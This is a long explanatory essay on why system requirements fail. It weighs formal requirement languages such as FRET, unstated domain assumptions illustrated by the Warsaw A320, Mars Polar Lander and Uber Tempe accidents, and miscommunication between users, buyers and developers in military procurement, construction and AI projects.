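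To evaluate the extension, they collected 391 requirements and tried to write each one in the new FRETish. They succeeded with 334, or 85 per cent.

| Source of the requirements | Expressed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier survey of industrial requirements | 108 | 133 |
| Papers citing that survey | 175 | 199 |
| A public benchmark for verification tools | 30 | 38 |
| RTX's system for taxiing, take-off and landing | 21 | 21 |

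Most of the failures involved kinds of timing that FRET could not express before either, such as an event that must occur between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The 85 per cent comes from a favourable sample, because the researchers left out requirements that their target logic cannot express, and many of the rest were already written as formulas. The figure shows that the language can express most such requirements, but it does not measure how often engineers would choose the right sentence.

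Getting the formulas right was hard even for specialists. The team tested its translations on more than 7,000 small random models, comparing each formula's result with a separately calculated answer. It caught one error in the formulas for requirements that apply only during a mode of operation, such as take-off. If the mode never ended, the faulty formula imposed no requirement. The right and wrong versions differed by one keyword, "weak" or "optional", and Mavridou and colleagues write that a person could easily have missed the error.

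No such test covers the step from free English to FRETish, so a person has to notice any mistakes. Their published examples contain one. The English version of a runway requirement requires detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the FRETish version has 0.9999. A detector that missed 99 intrusions out of 100 would satisfy the English version. RTX almost certainly wanted the FRETish version, since a similar requirement on the list has 99.99 per cent.

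### What precision costs

Mavin and colleagues chose patterned English because they thought formal notations had too many drawbacks. Engineers need training to use them, translating requirements into them can introduce new errors, and stakeholders who cannot read the result are shut out of the discussion. The team also doubted that people who write requirements want a software tool to help them.

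Formalisers mainly reply that engineers no longer have to write the formulas. Mavridou and colleagues agree that expecting developers to write logic directly is unrealistic and leads to mistakes, which is why FRET writes it for them. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements-Driven Verification*, from a European project on checking automated systems, recommends FRETish as a halfway stage because teaching engineers a full formal method while they are still working out what they want slows them down, and because specialists tend to formalise too much too early. EARS has also moved in this direction. In *Just Formal Enough*, Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues (2017) built an editor that checks EARS sentences against a glossary and analyses them automatically.

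They also say that FRETish is quick to learn. Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first but became effective "quite fast", because their requirements fell into recurring patterns. The later evaluation supports this, since five patterns covered about 70 per cent of the 334 requirements. RTX's engineers also called the learning period short, but added that understanding modes and conditions, which include the choice between "when" and "whenever", requires more than a beginner's intuition.

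These reports come from people who built FRET or worked closely with its builders, and none compares the effort a project takes with and without it. The most concrete figure comes from Mavridou and colleagues, who spent about 30 hours over several months confirming with RTX that the formulas for its 21 requirements meant what RTX intended. That is nearly an hour and a half per requirement, with a partner who already knew formal logic. A supporter of formal requirements could fairly reply that most of this time went on agreeing what the requirements meant, which any careful project has to do, but a system with thousands of requirements would still need a faster way to do it.

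Precision also has a drawback that better tools may not remove. Mokos and Katsaros (2020), in *A survey on the formalisation of system requirements and their validation*, accept that formalising ordinary language always loses some of what it can express, but argue that fixed patterns make omissions visible. When they wrote the requirements for a simple data queue using such patterns, an automatic check for missing information led them to define "full" and "empty".

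Language models may make the first draft easier to write. In one of their projects, Mavridou and colleagues found that translating ambiguous English first into FRETish and then into logic gave markedly more accurate formulas than translating in one step. They also cite gains of 18 to 43 per cent from using an intermediate language, though that study examined translation between programming languages. But when a model translates an ambiguous sentence into FRETish, it selects one reading, possibly without flagging the ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues made the same complaint in 2001 about language-processing tools that resolved ambiguities by default and left users to find out which reading had been used.

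## The view that the missing part is knowledge of the surroundings

A false domain assumption can cause a system to fail even when the requirement unambiguously states what was intended and the software follows it exactly. Researchers who hold the second view look for the cause of a failure in these assumptions, and argue that nobody checked the false one because nobody had written it down.

Jackson and Zave's zoo turnstile, which works only if nobody climbs over the barrier, is an early example of this view. They gave the general argument in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave later summed it up by writing that the environment "is the only thing" that matters for requirements.

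### What the formula demands

The core of the argument is the formula S ∧ W ⊨ R. It is now standard enough that *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

As before, S is the specification, W the domain assumptions and R the requirement. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every possible situation where S and W are both true. The formula does not guarantee R in situations where W is false.

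For the warehouse robot, R is "the robot never runs into anyone", and S is the rule that the wheels stop within half a second when the detector reports a person 1.5 metres ahead. W has to include at least that the detector reports everyone, that nobody steps in from the side, and that a robot with stopped wheels comes to rest within the remaining distance. If somebody spills water in the aisle, the last assumption can fail, and the robot can slide into a picker even though its wheels stopped on time.

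The program still satisfies its specification, so the second formula, P ⊨ S, still holds, and any test of the wheels will pass. The entailment of R is also still logically valid, as an argument with a false premise can be, but it no longer applies to this warehouse. If the engineers replace the false assumption with the truth about wet floors, the old S no longer entails R. They must either change S, for example to make the robot brake earlier, or keep the floor dry.

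*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as giving programmers enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of its environment. This saves them from having to study warehouses, but it also leaves them badly placed to notice a false assumption about the environment, because nothing in the specification will look wrong to them.

Zave and Jackson also proposed a way to connect a name such as "bus_signals" to something on the road, a problem the formalisers had left open. They say every basic term needs a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, drawing on their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a formal term means in the environment. Designations are written in ordinary language, so a formal specification still depends on some English sentences that people can misread.

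### An aircraft that did not count as landed

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The pilot in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway) and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. The requirement is that these devices work once the aircraft has landed, and that the spoilers and reversers do not deploy fully in the air, where they could cause a crash. The software cannot sense that the aircraft has landed, so the specification allowed the reversers to open only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The ground spoilers could extend under the same condition,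 or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

The hidden assumption was that an aircraft on the runway will very soon have its weight on both landing-gear legs or its wheels spinning on both sides, as happens on most landings. At Warsaw, the crew had heard warnings of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed. The tailwind was also well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots.

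The left leg did not register contact for another nine seconds. In that time the aircraft covered 755 metres with its spoilers and reversers locked, and the pilot found that the wheel brakes did not work either and asked his colleague for help. Once the left leg was down, the spoilers took two seconds to rise fully and the reversers five to reach full power. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning up, began working after about four seconds. Water on the runway then weakened the braking. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

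Without the lock's nine-second delay, the aircraft might just have stopped on the runway. The average deceleration during the rollout was about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft doing 170 knots needs about 1,820 metres to stop, and this one had 2,030 metres left when its right wheels touched. By the time the left leg registered, the aircraft needed about 1,490 metres and had only 1,275. But even at first contact the margin was only about 200 metres, and at that speed the few seconds the devices needed to deploy would have used up most or all of it.

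The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing and tried again. They listed the braking design as an influence on the crew's actions, along with a manual that did not explain how much runway a faster landing needs. They also noted that the crew could not override the lock. An obvious fix is to require less weight on each leg before the aircraft counts as landed, but this also makes it easier for a false signal to unlock the reversers in the air. Anyone choosing the threshold therefore has to know how the legs behave in flight as well as on wet runways.

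### A reason that did not reach the programmers

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The craft could not transmit during its descent, so nobody can be certain of the cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for one explanation "compelling" but warns that no flight data confirm it and that other failures remain possible. JPL, the NASA laboratory that reviewed the loss, sets out that explanation in detail in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

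The lander's engines had to keep firing until it touched the ground and then stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and counted two "touchdown" readings in a row from one sensor as a landing. W included the assumption that two such readings occur only when a leg is on the ground.

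Some of the engineers had evidence that this was false. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and in tests the jolt usually produced a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would give two readings in a row, and the software would store the result and never clear it. About a minute later, when the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the software would check whether any sensor was stuck on, find that none was, and cut the engines because of the stored result. The lander would have hit the ground at around 20 metres per second.

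The people who wrote the system requirements had tried to prevent this. They included a sentence that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height they later raised to 40. They meant the sentence to guard against faulty sensors and false signals but did not state that purpose in it. The same requirement had the software start reading the sensors much earlier, to keep the processor load steady. The software requirements document included the early readings but omitted the sentence about not using them.

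A line-by-line comparison of the two documents would have caught the missing sentence without anyone knowing about the legs, but restoring it might not have been enough. The faulty program did not cut the engines above 40 metres. It only stored a reading from higher up, and a programmer could have believed in good faith that storing a reading was not using it. That interpretation would have been very hard to hold if the sentence had continued "because the sensors give false signals when the legs unfold".

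There were other chances to find the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, and two weeks later a team reviewed the landing code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly. After correcting the wiring, they confirmed that pushing on the footpads registered as a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again.

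The fault came to light when an engineer testing the next lander, planned for 2001, pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway. That lander's developers fixed the fault with one line of code that reset the stored result on every cycle. In each of two tests in a cold vacuum chamber, the lander's legs produced false signals long enough to have shut down the engines. The official lesson in NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) is that software requirements must reflect how the hardware behaves, including its spurious signals. An independent team, quoted in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, said the underlying cause was inadequate software design and testing. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the testers planned their tests from the requirements and had no reason to simulate a signal that the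 requirements did not mention.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

The requirement was to avoid hitting people. The software classified each object it detected and gave it a typical goal for its class. It then combined that goal with the object's earlier movements to predict a path, and changed the car's speed or course if that path would meet the car's. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along it. A pedestrian near a crosswalk might cross, but pedestrians elsewhere had no goal. The software could still predict that a pedestrian without a goal would cross, as long as it kept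 classifying that person as a pedestrian and could observe their speed. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

So the design relied on people crossing at crosswalks, or at least on objects staying in the same class. The car's data show that the woman with the bicycle crossed outside a crosswalk and that the system changed its classification of her.

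| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
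| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

By the last row the car could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber allowed the software to. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limit. The software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently in that case, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

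The operator was there to catch such failures. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of risks as a contributing one. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. An attentive operator was another domain assumption, and it was a poor one because people are bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system. Research that the NTSB cites indicates that they get worse at it as the system gets more reliable.

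Uber almost certainly knew that people cross in the middle of the block, but its software design did not account for this. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

After the crash, Uber changed the specification and its test conditions. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when that could only make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, when it had previously been disabled. It put a second person back in the car and limited tests to a one-mile loop at 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than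 four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its factory system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movements. Each company was testing its own product after the crash, but the results suggest that the missing assumption mattered more than any limit on what the sensors could detect.

### Looking for the assumption first

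In all three cases the equipment mostly did what its designers had intended. The A320's lock worked, the lander's sensors gave the false signals they always gave, and Uber's system reported no faults on the night of the crash. A traditional safety analysis of what happens when each part breaks could therefore have missed all three. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works.

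An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car on course to hit somebody.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows the commands each controller can give, the feedback it gets, and the picture of the situation on which it acts.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.
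4. They work out how each unsafe case could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

For the Tempe car, the most important command is "brake". Two controllers can give it, the software and the operator, and the third step produces a table like this for the software:

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe case | What the specification then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not brake for someone walking into its lane | Braking for anyone on a crossing path, wherever they cross |
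| Given wrongly | The car brakes hard for nothing, with another car close behind | A limit on hard braking when the evidence is doubtful |
| Given too late | The car waits a second after detecting the danger | A limit on any delay, based on stopping distance |
| Stopped too soon | The car releases the brakes when the person's class changes | Braking until the person is clear, whatever their class |

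The second row conflicts with the others. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, so Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. STPA does not determine how to balance these dangers, but it has the same people consider both.

The fourth step identifies the domain assumptions. For the first row, this means asking why the software might not brake. It might predict that the person will stay where they are, either because it has just reclassified them and discarded their earlier positions, or because they are nowhere near a crosswalk and it has assigned them no goal. Each answer depends on a claim about the world that someone can check, such as "people on this road cross at crosswalks", which any of Uber's operators could have said was false. Asking the same questions about the operator reveals the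 missing alert. The software's one-second wait relied on the operator watching the road, but the operator had no signal that the software was waiting.

The crosswalk assumption is easy to find once somebody has died, so this example explains the method but doesn't show that it would have worked in 2017. The method also depends heavily on who takes part. If only programmers had carried out the fourth step, they might have accepted "people cross at crosswalks" just as the designers did.

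### Can anyone list them all?

The obvious objection is that the list of assumptions in W is endless. The warehouse robot depends on the floor being dry, level and strong enough, on pickers not carrying mirrors, and on countless other things that nobody would think to mention. Leahy and colleagues describe this as a problem of "unknown unknowns", in which developers cannot model an aspect of the environment that they do not know about and have to rely on their expectations instead. Those who think that no advance statement is ever complete base their whole case on this point.

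Defenders of the second view can reply that they need to list only the assumptions whose failure would lead to a serious loss. Working backwards from losses, as STPA does, keeps that list much shorter. The three accidents support this reply, because somebody already knew about landing on one leg in a crosswind, false signals from unfolding legs and people crossing mid-block. However, investigators can most easily trace an accident to a fact that somebody already knew, so cases like these may make the problem look more manageable than it is.

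Developers can also have the system check for signs that a critical assumption has failed. The lander could have compared its touchdown readings with its height, since a craft hanging from a parachute cannot have landed. Its check for faulty sensors ran only at 40 metres, after the false signal had ended. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of an object, which was evidence that its predictions about that object were unreliable. The car could have slowed down until the predictions settled.

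Detecting a failure is often easier than deciding how to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects a car's brakes weakening but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. The Warsaw aircraft would have posed the same kind of problem. During the nine seconds when its logic did not classify it as landed, its radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, never read more than 2 feet. A monitor could have detected the contradiction at once, but the designers would still have had to decide beforehand which instrument to trust, and the wrong choice could open the reversers in flight.

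## The view that users, buyers and developers mean different things

In all three accidents, somebody already knew the missing fact. People who hold the third view take this as evidence that communication failed between groups. They argue that somebody usually knows the wishes and facts a developer needs, but that these get lost when a person in one trade describes them to a person in another.

This differs from the ambiguity the formalisers complain about, where one careful reader could find both meanings of a sentence. A word can have one obvious meaning for every soldier and another for every programmer, so nobody in either group has a reason to look for a second. The word "use" in the Mars lander's requirements may have meant different things to different groups of readers in this way.

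### How one word comes to mean two things

Computer scientists at the University of Virginia have explained such mismatches with ideas from cognitive linguistics. On their account, people store meanings as categories arranged around a typical example. An office chair is near the centre of the category "seat", and a tree stump is at the edge. The edge depends on a person's experience, so two people can share a word but disagree about what it covers.

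A word also implies many details that the speaker leaves unsaid. Someone who hears "Look at that bird's nest!" will look up into a tree and expect twigs and perhaps eggs, though the speaker mentioned none of these. Linguists call this cognitive economy. It keeps speech short and works well as long as the speaker and listener have had similar experiences.

People in different trades often understand the same word differently. Sometimes the word names two different things, as when "monitor" means a screen to an office worker and a way of coordinating parts of a program to a programmer. The Virginia researchers consider it more dangerous when both people have the right thing in mind but one knows far more about it. A physicist and a layman can talk about "energy" for some time before either notices that the physicist means something much more exact. In the warehouse, the pickers and the analyst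 agreed on what a person was, but the pickers' idea included people crouching at shelves and backing out of side aisles, while the analyst probably pictured someone walking towards the robot.

The same account explains why experts also leave their most important terms undefined. In ordinary talk, people have a default level of detail, so they say "dog" rather than "mammal" or "retriever". Experts have a more specific default in their own field, so they use narrow technical categories as casually as other people say "dog" and don't realize that a listener might need a definition.

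Using different words for the same thing also causes trouble. The warehouse pickers said "people", the tender used "pedestrians" and the safety standard used "persons". A lawyer is likely to assume that these words differ in meaning, while an engineer may treat all three as the same.

These misunderstandings tend to last because listeners who have formed a picture readily accept new information that fits it and discount information that does not. The problem also recurs at every handover, from analyst to designer to programmer to tester. The Virginia researchers compare this to copying an analogue recording, which loses some quality with each copy.

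### Words that divide the makers and users of autonomous systems

The word "autonomous" can itself mean different things to engineers and operators. An engineer can call a system autonomous when only one of its functions is. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes Ukrainian drones that can carry out part of an attack autonomously, which helps when Russian jamming disrupts their radio links. Ukrainian units can order autonomous drones from an online catalogue. An operator who thought "autonomous" covered the whole flight would be wrong about which decisions they still had to make.

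Car makers and their customers can also understand automation levels differently. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to what the human has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. A buyer who reads the level as a score for driving skill will expect a Level 4 vehicle to go anywhere a Level 2 car can, but it may be a shuttle confined to one loop of road.

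"Pedestrian" has an everyday sense and a technical one. The NTSB's investigators called the woman who died in Tempe a pedestrian, as most people would, but Uber's software never classified her as one. The software used the word as a label for one class of detected objects, and a rule about pedestrians applied only to objects with that label.

Military policy contains several such terms. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine national and international statements of principle on military AI and found that most call for steps against bias without specifying what kind. A policy official probably means unfair treatment of a group of people, while a sensor engineer would take bias to mean a constant error in a reading, such as a rangefinder that always adds half a metre. A supplier could certify in good faith that it had removed the bias from a targeting system without ever having considered unfair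 treatment.

Lawyers and developers can also disagree about what counts as "new". Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined to check whether any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal to use. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol defines none of these terms. This matters more for software that developers keep retraining than for a tank. A developer may see a retrained target detector as a routine update, while a lawyer may see it as a new weapon because it will attack different things.

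The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might take this to mean deciding where and when to launch. An interface designer might think of a button that confirms each target, and a lawyer might think of having enough time and information to call off an attack. All three could approve the same requirements document while understanding it differently.

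### The domain map

The Virginia researchers proposed a remedy called a domain map, a set of definitions with strict rules. Developers read the requirements and mark every term that they do not understand or that they suspect has a special meaning. An expert in the field checks the list and adds any terms the developers missed. The two sides then define each term in common words, which everyone on the project understands in much the same way. They also define any technical term used in a definition, until only common words are left undefined. Definitions may not be circular, and developers may take them only from the map and the documents it refers to.

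The researchers tried it on 1,600 words from an international standard for track control, the systems that steer large ships along a planned route. The standard defined "sway" as "Athwartships component of ship motion (positive to starboard)". This does not help a programmer who doesn't know that "athwartships" means from side to side. In a domain map, "athwartships" and "starboard" would need their own entries. Some terms needed 12 layers of definition before only common words were left, and the average was five.

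The researchers acted as the developers, and an expert in marine systems checked their work. The excerpt contained 102 technical terms, about one in every 16 words, and the developers had overlooked six of them. The expert revised 55 of their 102 definitions. Many of his changes were minor, but the developers' definition of "bearing" was completely wrong. The definitions of 38 other terms depended on it directly or indirectly, though the mistake did not affect most of those definitions.

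The same group also rewrote the standard in a formal notation. They argue, as Jackson and Zave do with their designations, that a formal specification always needs definitions in ordinary language beside it.

The trial had one expert and no comparison group, and it produced corrected definitions rather than software, so it does not show that the map prevents faults. Some of the standard's terms were unclear even to the expert, which suggests that differences between trades were not the only problem. The method also works only if someone suspects that a word might be misunderstood. In the warehouse case, the analyst would probably never have listed "give way", because he would have thought he understood it.

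### Misunderstandings in customer interviews

The mismatches are easier to observe in conversation. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi describe 34 staged interviews in which customers explained their ideas for new systems to an analyst. Eleven of the customers were experts in other fields, such as art history, agronomy and health care, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari, who had studied ambiguity in written requirements, was the analyst in every interview. He noted each remark that he could not interpret, could not reconcile with what he already knew, could interpret in more than one way, or had misunderstood. The team collected 232 such remarks, about seven per interview.

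Ordinary words caused more misunderstanding than unfamiliar jargon, which did little harm. When the art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", Ferrari did not know the term, so he asked. But when a customer who wanted an automatic baby swing said "I want something that can change", he assumed she meant the speed of the rocking. He learned that she meant the direction only much later, when she described the controls. Another customer wanted windscreen wipers with "tap control". Ferrari imagined the driver tapping with a hand until the customer said that he did not want to use his hands and had meant making a tapping sound with his voice.

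The pattern of problems differed between the two groups of customers, as the third view would predict.

| Share of problem remarks | Experts in other fields | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst could not interpret the remark | 30% | 24% |
| The remark conflicted with his picture of the customer's field | 21% | not among the commonest |
| The remark had two or more acceptable meanings | not among the commonest | 24% |
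| He misread the remark and found out only later | 7% | 1% |

The last row, which counts cases of unconscious disambiguation, matters most for the safety of a finished system but is the least reliable. It includes only the misreadings that came to light before the interview ended, so the true number is unknown. The interviews with experts were also longer on average and mostly took place later, when Ferrari had become more alert to such errors. Ferrari and colleagues themselves classified the remarks, and they warn readers not to draw general conclusions from the percentages.

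The results also limit the third view, because Ferrari and the software engineers misunderstood one another even though they shared a trade. A shared vocabulary seems to change the kind of misunderstandings people have more than it removes them.

Ferrari and colleagues came to regard a misunderstanding as useful if somebody notices it. By their count, clearing one up revealed new, relevant information in 96 per cent of cases with the experts and 91 per cent with the software engineers. With the experts, this was usually a fact about their field. One customer who wanted a recycling app said that people would not be fined for certain mistakes. This puzzled Ferrari, who had never heard of fines for recycling badly, and so he learned that the customer's town issued them.

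Experts rarely volunteer such facts because they cannot tell which ones an outsider doesn't know. The art historian wanted software to help match paintings to painters. He knew that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, but he did not mention this until Ferrari asked which digital format they were in.

In a smaller share of cases, the customer did not know the answer either. A physician wanted software to help family doctors diagnose skin diseases, and said the main problem was unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but his example was of a family doctor who had prescribed the wrong drug. When Ferrari pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and decided that his main aim was to help family doctors recognise a disease that could be severe.

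### A requirement's way through procurement

In those interviews, the analyst could ask the customer directly. The people who will use a military system seldom talk directly with its developers, because requests go through a procurement office. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. The table follows an invented request from an infantry platoon that wants a small drone to "tell us whether the next street is clear".

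| Phase | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Assessment of operational requirements | Staff officers record a need to know whether a street is clear. The soldiers mean that nothing in it could hurt them. |
| Specification of technical requirements | Engineers write that the drone shall detect people and vehicles in a street from a height of 100 metres. |
| Exploration of suppliers and invitation of tenders | Companies offer drones with detectors for people and vehicles. |
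| Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Officials choose the cheapest drone that reaches the required detection rate. |
| Contract and delivery management | The drone finds people and vehicles in its acceptance tests, and the military pays for it. |
| Review | Soldiers report that the drone showed "clear" when there was a gunman at an upstairs window. |

In this version, the soldiers take part only in the first and last of the six phases. Some armies let troops try out equipment before buying it, but the phases themselves don't require anyone to consult the soldiers in between. During that time, officials and companies interpret the word "clear" for one another, and few of them may ever have had to cross such a street.

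Traditional procurement, which was developed for hardware and can take decades, also assumes that requirements will not change. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. Over such a period, many of the people who stated the original need will have moved to other jobs. The assumption also discourages questions, because a supplier who asks what "clear" means may appear to be reopening the contract.

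Goussac and Boulanin recommend that militaries write explicit, testable requirements before they invite tenders, and that these include their legal and ethical principles, which are difficult to add later. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, such as acceptable error rates and test procedures. This would help with words such as "bias", because suppliers would know what they have to prove. It would help less with "clear", because an exact error rate for detecting people in the street does not cover people at upstairs windows.

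Goussac and Boulanin see another opportunity in closer dialogue with suppliers. To match a product to a need, officials have to explain why they want it and how they will use it, and they may find that something simpler would do. But Goussac and Boulanin warn that industry could use the same dialogue to shape the military's requirements. The dialogue they describe is between the state and the supplier, so the soldiers will not take part unless officials invite them.

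Two of the countries studied have changed the sequence. Since 2024 the British defence ministry's policy has been to deliver a basic version quickly and improve it from experience, with limits of five years for equipment and three for digital projects. Soldiers would then find out about the upstairs window sooner, and the supplier could still correct it, although the first troops to use the drone would bear the risk. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from a state-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. The user is then also the buyer, so one fewer group has to interpret the requirements, but the unit still has to work out what the supplier means by "autonomous".

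The SIPRI report draws on published documents, a closed workshop and interviews with officials and other specialists. It identifies places where meaning could be lost but does not count how often that happens. Governments regard the risk as real. The UN's disarmament research institute ran five regional meetings on military AI in 2025. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that participants were concerned that "misaligned expectations" could get worse without structured, neutral channels between states and industry.

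### Clients and contractors in another industry

More direct evidence comes from road and railway construction, which has a similar chain of buyers and suppliers, although its products are not autonomous. For *Challenges of Requirements Communication and Digital Assets Verification in Infrastructure Projects*, Abdeen, Wnuk and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people at a client, a contractor and a design subcontractor. The $35 million road project had about 700 requirements of its own, plus an estimated 12,000 from general regulations. The $8.8 billion railway had about 1,000 of its own and 15,000 from regulations.

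Everyone on a project had the same documents, but each company interpreted them differently. A bridge engineer from one country could read a requirement differently from an engineer in another. The contractor's design manager said that nobody had told him what a requirement about temporary use of land meant, and his company had to bear extra costs. A manager at the client admitted that its staff often wrongly thought they were being clear.

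The chain also slowed down answers to questions. The subcontractor on the road project had to send any question for the client through the contractor. When the client made one very large change, its consultants took about a year to explain how they would interpret and carry it out. Delays like these give designers a strong incentive to guess rather than ask.

Many of the people affected could not use the documents at all. A requirements engineer on the railway said that the client could have a "super model" for talking to its supplier, but it would not help when talking to a restaurant owner in the city. The client had to prepare sketches and drawings for such people. Engineers can overlook this step because these people do not attend the technical meetings and so cannot say there that they don't understand.

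The railway client and contractor negotiated the requirements before fixing them, whereas the road client issued its requirements once. Abdeen and colleagues consider the railway's process superior. They may be right, but nobody could yet compare the results, because the railway project was still at an early stage and the researchers interviewed only the client's staff about it. The study was also small, and the researchers examined the road project in 2020.

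### What data scientists remembered

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. According to TechSpot, they had built machine-learning models in industry or universities, and each had at least five years' experience. The most common cause of failure they gave was that the people involved had misunderstood, or failed to explain, what problem the project was meant to solve.

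ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats one of RAND's examples. Business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price with the greatest profit margin, but the data scientists, who do not know the business well, may build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. The model can score well on every measure the team chose and still be useless. RAND recommended ensuring that technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting.

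This evidence supports the third view but has clear weaknesses. The interviewees were recalling past projects, and the managers they blamed had little chance to reply. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have led the findings to overemphasise failures of leadership. A manager asked about the same pricing project might have said that the engineers never asked what the price was for. The widely repeated figure that as many as 80 per cent of AI projects fail came from other research that RAND cited, not from these interviews. The interviews also predate AI agents writing much of the code, so they describe teams that worked differently from many today.

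Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes a later study based on observation instead of memory. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023, focusing on two projects by the same team. The team succeeded with a tool for distributing products to shops but failed with a later tool for raising the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll costs. Inexperience cannot explain the failure, because it came after the success.

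For the distribution tool, the developers could consult about ten specialists who reported to one boss, did the same job in the same way and expected the tool to help them. For the payroll tool, they faced nearly 200 store managers with different bosses and different kinds of shop. The developers had trouble finding out whom to ask, and many of the managers considered the ratio peripheral to running a shop and had little interest in explaining their work. Better definitions would not have done much about either problem. The study covers only two projects at one company, which the researchers chose because they clearly illustrated success and failure, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

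### Misunderstanding or conflicting interests

"Miscommunication" can also be a polite name for a conflict of interests. The purchasing manager in the warehouse may have understood perfectly what the pickers wanted. But a robot that clears the aisle for every cart moves fewer goods per hour, and the company pays for both the robots and the insurance. If she deliberately chose a robot that avoids injuries but does not give way, a domain map would only have helped the pickers find out sooner that she had decided against them.

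The construction projects support this objection. The road client had spent four years on its design, and the contractor had four to eight weeks to price it, in a competition decided by price alone. The contractor's tender manager called this "a very unhealthy situation". He understood the arrangement but objected that it left his company with the risk of any problem it failed to find in time. The interpretation of a vague requirement can also decide who pays for extra work, so each side has a reason to read it in its own favor.

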